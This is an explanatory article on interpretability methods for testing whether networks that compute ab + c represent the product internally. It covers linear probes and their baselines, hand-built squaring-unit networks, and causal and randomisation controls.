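# Do neural networks that compute a product and then a sum represent the product in their middle layers?

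## What does it mean for a network to represent the product?

The function y = ab + c multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Given a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, a person works out 2 × 3 = 6 and then 6 + 4 = 10. The 6 is an intermediate quantity, a value that the step-by-step solution needs but that is neither an input nor the final answer. The only intermediate quantity in this function is the product p = ab.

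An artificial neural network can learn the same function from examples alone. A training program gives it many triples of numbers, each with the right answer, and adjusts the network until its outputs match. The trained network then returns 10 for 2, 3 and 4, but it may not represent the product, 6, anywhere between the input and the output. Checking whether it does takes some care, partly because people mean different things by "represent".

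The question matters beyond arithmetic because interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, want to read the unwritten steps of a model's calculation, partly to compare them with the steps the model writes down. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) attempts this for language models that write out a long multiplication, and examines whether the model internally follows the written procedure or simply recalls the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) has a small example of detecting an unwritten step. Just before the model writes the result of 6 + 8 + 1 = 15, where the 1 is a carry, a readout of its internal state gives more probability to 14, the subtotal without the carry, than to 15. The paper treats such readouts only as descriptions of what the internal state might contain. All such work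 depends on the steps existing inside the model in some readable form. Arithmetic is a good place to check this because everyone agrees on what the steps should be.

### Layers, activations and training

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the list it produces for a given input is called its activations. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron, each unit of a layer computes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a layer has two units, and the first has the weights 1, −1 and 0.5. For the input (2, 3, 4), its weighted sum is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, which the ReLU leaves at 1. The second unit, with the weights −1, 0 and 0.25, gets −2 + 0 + 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The layer's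 activations are then (1, 0), and neither number is 6, the product of the first two inputs.

*Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024) expresses a multilayer perceptron as Wₙσ(Wₙ₋₁ … σ(W₁x)), where each W is a layer's table of weights and σ is the nonlinear function. The network needs σ to compute a product, because without it the layers reduce to a single weighted sum of a, b and c, which cannot multiply two of its inputs together.

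A transformer, the design behind today's language models, works on a sequence. The text "2 × 3 + 4 =" arrives as a row of pieces called tokens, and the network keeps a running list of numbers, a vector, at each token position. That running vector is the residual stream, a picture of the transformer that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out. A layer adds to the stream and does not overwrite it. First an attention step brings in information from other positions, then a small multilayer perceptron computes something from what now stands at its own position. Leaving aside some rescaling, the formulas that Gao and colleagues give come down to two additions:

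- x̂ = x + attention(x)
- new x = x̂ + MLP(x̂)

The input and whatever an early layer adds therefore stay available to later layers, unless a later layer cancels them. *Talking Heads* found that earlier layers in two language models write features into small subspaces of the stream, and later layers read them from those subspaces.

Training usually affects these inner numbers only indirectly. *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes a method that repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the difference between the actual output and the desired one. If a network answers 9.5 for (2, 3, 4), the squared error is (9.5 − 10)² = 0.25. No term in this error compares an inner number with the product, 6.

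A network can also reach the answer 10 without computing the product, 6. If a is not zero, y equals a(b + c/a), which takes a division, an addition and then a multiplication: 4/2 = 2, 3 + 2 = 5, 2 × 5 = 10. Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026) note in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* that several computation graphs, or schemes of steps, can express the same function, so examples of inputs and answers need not single out one of them. Still, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams reported that hidden units, those between input and output, come to represent important features of a task even though only the output error drives the training. So a middle layer may well represent the product even if training doesn't require it.

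### Readable, formed first, used

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "represent", which has looser and stricter senses. In the loosest sense, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. By that standard, a layer that only copies a and b already represents ab, because anyone who has both numbers can multiply them. A stricter sense requires the information to be useful for the task or in a usable format, and researchers often take "usable" to mean that a linear formula can extract it. The retina's output contains the identity of the object in view, but not in a usable format, because making that identity explicit takes much more processing. The strictest sense requires the system to use the state, so that the state has a causal effect on what happens downstream.

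For ab + c, there are three claims to keep apart, and each calls for its own evidence.

- A linear formula can recover p from a middle layer. The evidence is the accuracy, on fresh inputs, of a linear probe, which is a linear formula that a researcher fits afterwards to a layer's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the tool.
- The network forms p before it forms the answer. Here the evidence is about order: whether p becomes readable at an earlier point than y. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) looks for this kind of order in language models by training a separate probe for every layer and token position.
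- The network produces the answer from p. This takes an intervention. If a researcher changes the 6 inside the network to a 7 and leaves the rest alone, the output should go from 10 to 11.

None of these implies the next. If a late layer already holds the answer y and still holds c, a linear probe can recover the product from that layer by subtraction, since p = y − c. When y is 10 and c is 4, the probe gets 6 even if the network never computed 6 on the way to its answer. And even if the product does appear early, it may be a by-product that no later layer uses.

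A network may also use a quantity that a linear probe misses. In *How Do Transformers “Do” Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained 25 small transformers on y = wx, where the network had to infer w from earlier pairs of x and y. Some models encoded w linearly, some encoded it through its square, and in others the probes found no encoding. The paper defines an intermediate as a quantity that the transformer uses in its computation. Under that definition, we could call ab an intermediate of a network only after running a causal test. It seems more convenient to use the word for any quantity calculated partway through the arithmetic, whether or not the network uses it.

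The exchange of 6 for 7 has a counterpart in the philosophical idea of misrepresentation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) requires that a state be able to misrepresent, in addition to meeting conditions on information and use. A state that represents the product should be able to get it wrong, and a network that uses the state would then make a matching error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has similar information and use conditions but leaves misrepresentation off its list of diagnostic criteria, arguing that even a mostly inaccurate representation can support success at a particular task. This disagreement doesn't affect the arithmetic case, and both lists require more than a successful probe.

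A study of this function shows how researchers can conflate these claims. TabPFN is a transformer trained on many synthetic datasets. It predicts the missing value in a new table row from example rows that the user supplies, without further training. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, gave it rows that followed z = a·b + c and fitted probes to its layers. The probe for a·b improved sharply at layer 6 and got worse at the last layer. From this they concluded that the model performs "structured, hierarchical computation" that mirrors the order of operations.

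Gupta, Sethi and Kumar measured whether a probe could read the product from the network. Their other results make it harder to argue that the network computes the product before the final answer, z, because a probe could already extract z at layer 5. The probes did not all cover the same positions in the network, so a gap of one layer proves little, but it certainly doesn't show that the product came first. Another probe, at the position where the answer forms, recovered a, b, c and ab from about layer 5. Where z and c are both readable, ab is readable too, because it equals z − c. The researchers ran no causal test of whether the model uses the product, and listed such tests as future work.

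In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did intervene, using a later version of the model and the same formula. They ran the model on corrupted inputs and restored activations from a clean run. Restoring a whole layer recovered almost the entire prediction at every depth. This was expected whatever the layers contain, because a whole layer carries everything the later layers work from. Finer interventions identified which parts of the attention step mattered most, and at which layers. None of them replaced only the product, so we still don't know whether TabPFN adds c to a stored ab. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026), a paper on the same family of models, calls this probing and localisation work preliminary, which seems fair.

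Being able to decode a quantity from a network does not show that the network uses it to compute its answer. Darade and Thorat (2026) give a good example in *Represented Is Not Computed*. They trained transformers to report a chosen digit of a number after conversion to another base. Linear probes recovered the intermediate quantities in the textbook formula, but the route they traced to the answer from one of the positions where decoding worked best did not carry those quantities.

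### Why a product tells more than a sum

Some two-step calculations cannot test even the claim about readability. One example is a − (b − c). A person does the bracket first, so for 9 − (5 − 2) the intermediate quantity is 3 and the answer is 6. But b − c is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights 0, 1 and −1, and a linear probe computes a weighted sum plus a constant. So if a linear probe can recover b and c from a layer, one can also recover b − c, even if the network never subtracts c from b and instead computes a − b + c in a single step. A probe on the raw input would also recover b − c perfectly.

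A transformer's residual stream can carry the inputs from layer to layer, so a probe that finds b − c in a middle layer may be detecting only the inputs b and c themselves.

The product is different, because no linear formula in a and b equals ab. For any formula αa + βb + γ, the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to α + β + 2γ, and so do the values at (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the product, the first pair adds up to 0 + 1 = 1 and the second to 0 + 0 = 0, so no choice of α, β and γ gives ab. Adding a term in c does not help, because the same argument applies with c held fixed.

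The same four cases also rule out any formula that adds a function of a alone to a function of b alone. This matters for language models, which may store many facts about the token "2" and about the token "3" without having combined the two. A linear probe cannot compute ab exactly from those separate facts, however many there are. If a probe does recover the product exactly over a full range of inputs, then some earlier step has combined a and b nonlinearly.

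Approximate recovery of the product is much weaker evidence. When a and b run from 1 to 9, the linear formula 5a + 5b − 25 is quite close to the product near the middle of the range, giving 40 for 6 × 7 instead of 42. Its error is (a − 5)(b − 5), so it is exact when either number is 5 and poor when both are at the ends of the range. For 1 × 1, it gives −15. A probe fitted to a layer that holds only copies of a and b could find such a formula and score fairly well even though the network had not multiplied them. The probe's score for ab is therefore informative only when compared with the score of a probe fitted to the raw inputs on the same examples.

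## Must a network that computes ab + c contain ab?

A network that computes ab + c need not contain ab. Two networks can return ab + c for every input even though a linear probe recovers ab exactly from the middle layer of one and fails on the other. Both networks are small enough to build by hand, using a standard method for multiplying with a network.

### Multiplying with squares

A unit takes a weighted sum and applies a fixed function to it, so it has no direct way to multiply two inputs. An identity from school algebra gets around this:

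ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4

If the fixed function is squaring, one unit can compute (a + b)² and another (a − b)². The next weighted sum then subtracts the second from the first and divides by 4, which gives ab. For 2 and 3, this is (25 − 1)/4 = 6. Bowdoin College's *Can neural networks multiply?* includes a homework exercise on finding a multiplier of this kind with a single hidden layer.

Few networks use squaring units, but any smooth curve that bends looks like a parabola close up. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) uses this to multiply two numbers u and v with four units of almost any smooth nonlinear function σ. The units compute σ(u + v), σ(−u − v), σ(u − v) and σ(v − u). Adding the first two outputs and subtracting the other two cancels the constant and linear parts of σ and leaves approximately 4σ₂uv, where σ₂ is the second derivative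 of σ at zero. Dividing by 4σ₂ then gives approximately uv.

The approximation improves as the inputs shrink, so the network scales its inputs down before these units and scales the result up afterwards. For example, if σ is the exponential function, for which σ₂ = 1, and the network scales 2 and 3 down to 0.2 and 0.3, the four units output 1.6487, 0.6065, 0.9048 and 1.1052. These combine to 0.0613, and multiplying by 100 gives 6.13. Shrinking the inputs by a factor of 100 instead of 10 gives 6.001.

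A ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces, so over a continuous range it can only approximate a square. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, showed how to do this cheaply for x between 0 and 1. The building block is a tooth-shaped function g, which rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the range and falls back to 0 over the second half. Three ReLU units are enough for one tooth, and feeding g into itself doubles the number of teeth. The square is then roughly

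x² ≈ x − g(x)/4 − g(g(x))/16 − g(g(g(x)))/64

and so on. For x = 0.3 the successive approximations are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.09375, closing in on 0.09. Each further term divides the worst-case error by four. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) restates the construction with layers at most five units wide. To multiply, Yarotsky combined three such squares, of x + y, x and y, and *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) builds its multiplication step from the same three.

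The extra layers in this construction only make the approximation of the squares more accurate. A ReLU network may use eight layers to multiply, so its depth alone doesn't show that it multiplies first and adds later. When the inputs can take only a few values, ReLU units need no extra depth. For example, if a and b are always −1, 0 or 1, then ab is exactly (|a + b| − |a − b|)/2, which takes four ReLU units in one layer.

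No single unit in these general constructions has to output 6 when the inputs are 2 and 3, because the product exists only as a weighted sum of several units' outputs. In the networks described in *Approximation of functions with one-bit neural networks* (Güntürk and Li, 2023), every hidden unit applies ρ(t) = t²/2, so a unit that receives ab outputs ρ(ab), which is 18 for 2 and 3, instead of ab itself. The next layer can still use the product. If one layer supplies ρ(a + b), ρ(a), ρ(b) and c, a unit in the next can form the weighted sum ρ(a + b) − ρ(a) − ρ(b) + c, which equals ab + c. At (2, 3, 4) this sum is 12.5 − 2 − 4.5 + 4 = 10, and the unit outputs ρ(10) = 50. A researcher who inspected the units one by one would never see a 6, although a linear probe on the whole earlier layer would find the product.

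### The separated and the mixed network

Both example networks have three inputs, one hidden layer of four squaring units, and a readout, the final weighted sum that produces the output. The separated network uses two units for the product and two for c. In the mixed network, every unit receives all three inputs.

| | Separated network | At (2, 3, 4) | Mixed network | At (2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
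| h₁ | (a + b)² | 25 | (a + b + c + 1)²/2 | 50 |
| h₂ | (a − b)² | 1 | (a + b − c − 1)²/2 | 0 |
| h₃ | (c + 1)² | 25 | (a − b + c − 1)²/2 | 2 |
| h₄ | (c − 1)² | 9 | (a − b − c + 1)²/2 | 8 |
| Output | (h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄)/4 | 10 | (h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)/4 | 10 |

A linear probe can recover the product perfectly from the separated network, where it equals (h₁ − h₂)/4, but no linear probe can do so from the mixed network. When the mixed network's squares are multiplied out, the only terms in ab and c are ab + c in each of h₁ and h₂, and −ab − c in each of h₃ and h₄. Any weighted sum of the four units therefore has the same coefficient for ab as for c, whereas the product alone needs a coefficient of 1 for ab and 0 for c. Adding a constant to the probe does not change these coefficients.

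A nonlinear probe could not recover ab for every input either, because the mixed network's hidden layer loses some of the information needed. The inputs (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) both produce the hidden activations 8, 2, 2 and 0, but the product is 2 for the first input and 0 for the second. The answer is 2 for both, and the network's output is correct for every input. Even in the loosest sense of "represent", this layer represents the product only partially.

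How well can a linear probe do on the mixed network? The usual score is R², the share of a quantity's variance that a prediction accounts for. A perfect prediction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the mean scores 0. Suppose a, b and c are independent standard normal numbers, which have mean 0 and variance 1. By adding and subtracting units, a probe can get four separate quantities out of the layer:

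- ab + c
- ac + bc + a + b
- ac − bc − a + b
- a² + b² + c² + 1

Only ab + c is correlated with ab, so the best linear prediction of the product is half the answer, (ab + c)/2. At (a, b, c) = (2, 3, 4), this gives 5 instead of 6. The error, (ab − c)/2, has variance 0.5, and the product has variance 1, so R² is 0.5. A probe on the raw inputs would score 0, so someone could easily mistake the 0.5 for a partial trace of the product, even though the probe has only read off the answer.

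The score also depends on the spread of c. If c has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, ab + c is nearly equal to ab, so the same probe on the same mixed network scores 0.99.

### A whole family of networks

The separated and mixed networks both compute ab + c from the squared distances of two points from the origin, but they use different axes. The points are (a + b, c + 1) and (a − b, c − 1), and ab + c is a quarter of the difference between their squared distances. At (a, b, c) = (2, 3, 4), the points are (5, 5) and (−1, 3), their squared distances are 50 and 10, and (50 − 10)/4 = 10. The separated network computes the squared distances in the usual coordinates, as 25 + 25 and 1 + 9. The mixed network first rotates the axes by 45 degrees and gets 50 + 0 and 2 + 8. Rotating the axes doesn't change the distances, so every angle gives a network that computes ab + c exactly.

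For standard normal inputs, the best linear probe for the product has an R² of (1 + cos²2θ)/2, where θ is the rotation angle. R² falls from 1 at 0 degrees to 0.75 at 22.5 degrees and 0.5 at 45 degrees, while the output stays the same.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) showed this freedom more generally in *Not all solutions are created equal*. They worked out every optimal solution for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function, and found that the hidden layer can change continuously while the output stays the same. To illustrate this, they chose weights that arranged the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, with no loss of accuracy on the task.

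A preference for small weights would not favor either the separated or the mixed network. If the factor of ½ in the mixed units goes into their incoming weights, the squares of all weights and biases add up to 8.25 in both networks, because rotating the axes does not change that total. Experiments are therefore needed to determine what training tends to produce.

Squaring units are a special case, because the axes can be turned freely only when the units' outputs add up to a distance, as squares do. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose units raise a sum to a fixed power. It gives conditions under which the function a network computes almost always determines its weights, apart from reordering and rescaling the units. For three inputs, four hidden units and one output, the condition requires a power of at least 3,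 so squares don't meet it. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026) proves a related result for networks without biases. For almost all polynomial activation functions of high enough degree, the function the network computes determines its weights, apart from the order of the units, unless some units are inactive or redundant.

These theorems support the objection but also limit it, because trained networks usually have more units than they need. Usevich and colleagues showed that adding one unit to any hidden layer of a network in their class allows infinitely many versions of the same function. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that the function-preserving changes they studied consist of adding, duplicating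 and rescaling features. Some features have to stay, but a network can also contain others that have no effect on its output. For instance, if the mixed network gained two units for (a + b)² and (a − b)², with readout weights of zero, a probe could recover the product perfectly even though the network doesn't use those units.

The mixed network has a ReLU counterpart, a deep network whose early layers approximate the four mixed squares as closely as desired. The squares are never negative, so a last hidden layer of four ReLU units can pass them on unchanged. A linear probe on that layer has the same problem as before. The earlier layers may reveal more, because subtracting ReLU(−t) from ReLU(t) gives back t, whereas a squaring unit loses the sign of t. In a wide layer, then, c may well remain readable.

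### Why the addition hides the order of steps

In the separated network, the multiplication does not come before the addition in any observable sense. The readout adds four numbers at once. We can group them as (h₁ − h₂)/4 + (h₃ − h₄)/4, but nothing in the network corresponds to the brackets. Linear probes for p and for the answer, y, both score 1 on the hidden layer.

The same happens in larger networks. If the product p and c are both linearly decodable from a layer, meaning that linear probes can predict them on fresh inputs, then so is the answer y = p + c, because adding the two probes gives a probe for y. The product therefore can't become decodable at an earlier layer than the answer wherever c is already decodable, as it often is in a transformer's residual stream. If p does become decodable before y at some position, the reason may be that c is not yet decodable there.

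If a network computes y = ab + c exactly, and its readout is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer plus a constant, then a linear probe can recover the product p = ab from that layer if and only if one can recover c. Subtracting a probe for p from the readout gives a probe for c, since c = y − p, and subtracting a probe for c gives one for p. Both p and c are linearly decodable at this layer in the separated network, and neither is in the mixed network.

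The same equivalence holds for imperfect probes. Because y can be read exactly from this layer, the best predictions of p and c have equal and opposite errors. The two probes therefore have the same mean squared error, and their R² values differ only if p and c have different variances. A successful probe for the product at this layer shows that c is still readable there, but not that the network multiplied before it added. The equivalence does not directly apply to a language model, whose readout gives scores for possible next tokens rather than a single number.

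### Tasks that make the order visible

The plain sum causes the problem, so changing the task can help. There are at least three ways to change it, and each leaves some doubt.

**Giving the model c after a and b** can show whether it forms the product before the sum. A language model that reads "2 × 3 + 4 =" from left to right has not yet received the 4 when it processes the plus sign, so its activations there cannot depend on c or on the answer. If a probe can read 6 from them and the inputs alone do not explain its success, the model formed the product before it could have formed the sum. Writing the problem as "4 + 2 × 3 =" would remove this advantage because the model would receive c first. Finding no product at the plus sign would be weaker evidence, because the model may multiply only after it receives c, or may combine all three inputs at once, as the mixed network does.

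**The sum can be replaced with a nonlinear step**, such as taking the larger of the two numbers, max(ab, c), which a ReLU network can compute as c + ReLU(ab − c). No weighted sum of ab and c gives this maximum, so a layer can hold both without already holding the answer. A network that follows the formula needs both ab − c and c from the layer before, and a linear probe can add them to get ab. Subtracting c from the answer no longer gives ab. For the inputs 2, 3 and 9, both c and the answer are 9, which isn't enough to determine that the product is 6. When ab is larger, the answer is ab, so the informative cases are those in which c is larger.

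Tasks that involve remainders need more care. Suppose the task is to find the remainder when ab + c is divided by 7, which is 3 when a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4. The mixed network's four units could supply the total, 10, and later layers could take the remainder. The experiment would then show that the network forms the sum before the remainder, but not whether it forms the product. The remainder when ab is divided by c, which is 2 here, is a better choice because the product and c have different roles in the calculation.

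When the target is abc instead of ab + c, ab and c may both be linearly decodable while abc is not. A network of squaring units needs a second nonlinear layer to compute abc, because a single layer of squares can produce ab but no product of three different inputs. Güntürk and Li describe such a network, with ρ(x) = x²/2. For a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, its second layer outputs ρ(ab + c) = 50, ρ(ab) = 18 and ρ(c) = 8, and the readout computes 50 − 18 − 8 = 24. The unit that outputs ρ(ab) receives exactly ab = 6 as its weighted sum.

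Networks with other activation functions do not need this second stage. Lin and colleagues proved that the smallest single hidden layer of generic smooth units that can multiply n numbers has 2ⁿ units. A network could therefore compute abc with eight units and no intermediate product. Multiplying 32 numbers in one layer would take more than four billion units, but a deep network that multiplies them in pairs needs only 124, four for each of 31 multiplications. For ReLU networks, Nagler and Langer (2026) proved in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* that deep networks can approximate a chain of functions at a rate set by the function in the chain that is hardest to approximate. Both results concern which networks exist, and training may still produce a different one.

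A network can also multiply three or more numbers in different orders. To compute 2 × 3 × 4, it may start with 2 × 3 = 6, 3 × 4 = 12 or 2 × 4 = 8, so a researcher would need to probe for all three products before concluding that the network had skipped the intermediate step.

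## What does a linear probe's score show, and what must it be compared with?

To probe a trained network for the product, a researcher freezes its weights and runs it on several thousand triples of a, b and c. Each triple gives one list of activations, h, at every layer. The researcher then fits a linear probe for the product p = ab:

p ≈ w·h + k

Each layer gets its own weights w and constant k. Researchers usually fit these by ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. They then compute R² on triples not used in the fitting and plot it against depth. Zhou and colleagues used 4,096 examples to fit each probe, 2,048 to choose λ from a range between 0.0001 and ten million, and another 2,048 for the final score, which they computed only once.

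In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used probes at many layers to predict the network's own target, the class of an image, and the error fell almost steadily with depth. The score for an intermediate quantity can instead rise and then fall. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026), the first difference of a number sequence (one term minus the term before) becomes readable after layer 7, with an R² above 0.8, and then fades slightly. Probes at a control position scored below zero, which is worse than guessing the mean. But a difference is linear in its inputs, so these scores alone don't show that the model subtracted.

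In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue that a probe's score depends on the probe's own ability to learn the task as well as on the representation it is given. The score also depends on how the researcher fitted the probe, the spread of the inputs, and what else the layer contains. An R² of 0.9 for the product is therefore hard to interpret until we know what score those other factors would produce on their own.

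### Penalties and fresh inputs

The penalty keeps the probe from relying on accidents. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked this out for the principal directions of a layer, a set of directions along which the activations vary without being correlated. With n examples, the probe's weight along each direction is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Suppose the product has variance 1 and a direction unrelated to it has variance 0.0001. On 100 examples, chance typically gives them a covariance of about 0.001. Without a penalty, the probe's weight on that direction is 0.001/0.0001 = 10. With λ = 1, the weight is 0.001/0.0101, or about 0.1. The weight on a useful direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 only falls from 0.5 to 0.495.

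Emneby and colleagues saw the effect when they probed the language model Llama-2-7B for people's birth years. The unpenalised probe's errors correspond to an R² of about 0.95 on the examples used to fit it and about 0.62 on new ones. For the penalised probe, the R² was 0.73 on the fitting examples and 0.72 on new ones.

Testing on fresh inputs doesn't reveal every such problem. In a much smaller transformer, the unpenalised probe also did better on new inputs than the penalised one, yet moving the activations along the unpenalised probe's directions had almost no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ by the effect of interventions, even if this makes the probe somewhat less accurate. A researcher who wants to know only whether the product is readable can still choose λ by validation error, but shouldn't then assume that the probe's direction is the one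 the network uses.

### What the inputs and the answer already predict

How well a probe can predict ab from copies of a and b alone depends on the mean and spread of the inputs. Suppose a and b are independent, with the same mean μ and the same variance σ². Splitting each into its mean and its deviation gives

ab = μ² + μ(a − μ) + μ(b − μ) + (a − μ)(b − μ)

The first three terms are a linear formula in a and b. The last term is uncorrelated with both inputs, so no linear formula can predict any of it. The linear part has variance 2μ²σ² and the last term has variance σ⁴. The best formula in the raw inputs therefore scores

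R² = 2μ²σ²/(2μ²σ² + σ⁴) = 2μ²/(2μ² + σ²)

For digits from 0 to 9, the mean is 4.5 and the variance is 8.25, which gives a score of 40.5/48.75 = 0.83. The problem can be worse with larger numbers. For whole numbers from 90 to 99, the score is 0.9995, because the product is nearly linear in the inputs over such a narrow range. If the inputs have mean zero, the score is 0, so centred inputs are the best choice when the researcher controls the data.

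The answer is a second source of free accuracy. If c is independent of a and b, the covariance of ab with y = ab + c is simply Var(ab). The best linear prediction of the product from the answer alone then scores

R² = Var(ab)²/(Var(ab) · Var(y)) = Var(ab)/(Var(ab) + Var(c))

For standard normal inputs this is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, the same score that a probe gets on the mixed network. The next table gives both baselines when a, b and c have the same distribution.

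| Values of a, b and c | R² from a and b | R² from y |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 9 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Digits 1 to 9 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 6/7, or 0.86 | 0.37 |
| Standard normal | 0 | 0.5 |

On digits 0 to 9, a probe that scores 0.95 does better than a linear prediction from the raw inputs, which scores 0.83, but worse than one from the answer alone. It helps to rescale the score against the input baseline. If a layer carries a and b and its probe reaches 0.90, the probe has recovered (0.90 − 0.83)/(1 − 0.83), or about 41%, of what the linear prediction from the inputs leaves unexplained.

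Language models may store a digit as a category rather than a quantity, which lets a probe use any function of a plus any function of b. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, allows for this by fitting the same probe to a separate 0-or-1 variable for each possible value of each digit, and calls its accuracy the copy ceiling. This extra freedom doesn't help the probe predict the value of a product when a and b are independent, because (a − μ)(b − μ), where μ is the mean of each input, averages to zero for every fixed a and every fixed b. It can help a great deal when the inputs are dependent. For example, if a always equals b, the product is a², which the probe can predict perfectly from the 0-or-1 variables because it is a function of a alone.

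Predicting a number's logarithm can also make a probe's score misleading. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, probed language models for numbers of 2 to 10 digits, and predicted log₂ of each number to cope with the wide range. R² was high at every layer, but fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the true number. If the numbers of each length are evenly spread, the digit count alone gives an R² of about 0.99 on this scale. Zhu and colleagues studied sums, for which the logarithm is a reasonable choice. It would not work as a test for a product, because log(ab) = log a + log b, so a linear probe could score 1 on a layer that holds log a and log b separately, even if the network has not multiplied a and b.

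### The same network before training

An untrained layer can also score well, because its random weights mix the inputs nonlinearly. A squaring unit with random weights and a random constant outputs a mixture of ten terms: a constant, a, b, c, a², b², c², ab, ac and bc. Nine such units and the probe's own constant are almost always enough to isolate ab. A probe on this layer scores 1 before any training, while a probe on the trained mixed network, which has four units, scores 0.5. With ReLU units, the probe recovers ab only approximately, but the approximation improves as the layer gets wider.

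The effect is common in practice. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* found that the random layers of an untrained image classifier cut the probe error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. In Darade and Thorat's base-conversion study, probes could read some intermediate quantities nearly as well at initialisation as after training. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports an extreme case. In a network that builds candidate drug molecules, the probe's score for drug-likeness was 0.586 after training and 0.581 before, although only the trained network could produce good molecules.

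A probe's score on one untrained copy of the network gives a rough comparison, but scores on several copies allow a statistical test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes repeating the whole analysis on B randomised networks. The p-value is then (1 + the number of randomised networks that score at least as well as the trained one)/(B + 1). If none of 20 randomised networks scores as well as the trained one, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

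When the paper applied this test to probes for sentiment in the language model BERT, every layer scored better than random guessing, but no layer's score was statistically distinguishable from the scores of 100 randomised copies. A milder version keeps the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for the input tokens) and randomises only the later layers. In a small language model, probes for place coordinates had an R² of about 0.45 on the embeddings alone. This fell to 0.38 after the randomised layers and rose slightly through the trained ones. The equivalent test for ab would separate the layers' contribution to the probe's score from that of a convenient encoding of the input numbers.

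If the trained and untrained scores are equal, the probe's score is not evidence that training created the representation. The trained network may still use the product. For example, training could leave the nine random squaring units unchanged and adjust only the readout, and the network would then compute ab + c exactly.

### Arbitrary labels and new pairs

Two digits form only 100 pairs. If a researcher splits the triples at random, the same pairs appear in both the training and test sets with different values of c, and a probe can succeed by recognising the pair.

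Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure this kind of memorisation. They gave each English word an arbitrary label from a set of 45 and used the same label wherever the word appeared. A linear probe on the language model ELMo reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the arbitrary labels. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer.

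An arithmetic version would give each pair a fixed, arbitrary number, so that 2 and 3 might always go with 41. For regression, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the true values at random and reports 1 minus the ratio of the real error to the shuffled error. But shuffling the products across all the triples gives 2 and 3 a different number each time, so it can reveal overfitting but not whether the probe recognizes pairs.

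Networks can recognize specific pairs of inputs. Just before the language model Qwen2.5-7B wrote the sum or difference of two digits, Shalev Merin's probes could read four random functions of those digits with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00, as high as for the sum and difference. The model had combined the digits, but a successful probe for the sum at that point was not evidence that it had added them.

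A simpler safeguard is to fit the probe on, say, 80 of the 100 pairs and score it on the other 20. If the layer merely labels each pair, the probe can't use those labels to predict the products of new pairs. The control task adds little to this test, because its arbitrary numbers can't be predicted for unseen pairs either. Pairs such as (3, 7) and (7, 3) should stay on the same side of the split, since a network that ignores the order of its inputs represents both in the same way.

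### Removing the inputs and the answer

Researchers can also measure what a layer adds to quantities they already know. *Conditional probing* (2021) fits one probe on the known quantities and the layer's activations, and another on the known quantities with zeros in place of the activations, so any gain must come from the layer. If the known quantities are a, b and c, and these are independent, a gain in predicting ab shows that the layer has combined a and b nonlinearly.

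Adding the answer y to the known quantities makes the control too strict, because the product is just y − c. Leaving c out doesn't solve the problem, because the layer itself may encode c. When the answer is the plain sum of the product and c, no linear control of this kind can distinguish a layer that stores the product from one that stores y and c.

Shalev Merin met the same limit when studying Ouro-1.4B, a language model that passes its input through the same layers several times. Merin found a weak trace of a + b, which was never written out, that remained after controlling for the inputs and the answer, but could not distinguish it from the answer with c added back.

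### When a linear probe fails

A score no better than the baselines may mean that the layer doesn't contain the product, that it stores the product in a nonlinear form, or that it stores the product too weakly for the probe to detect.

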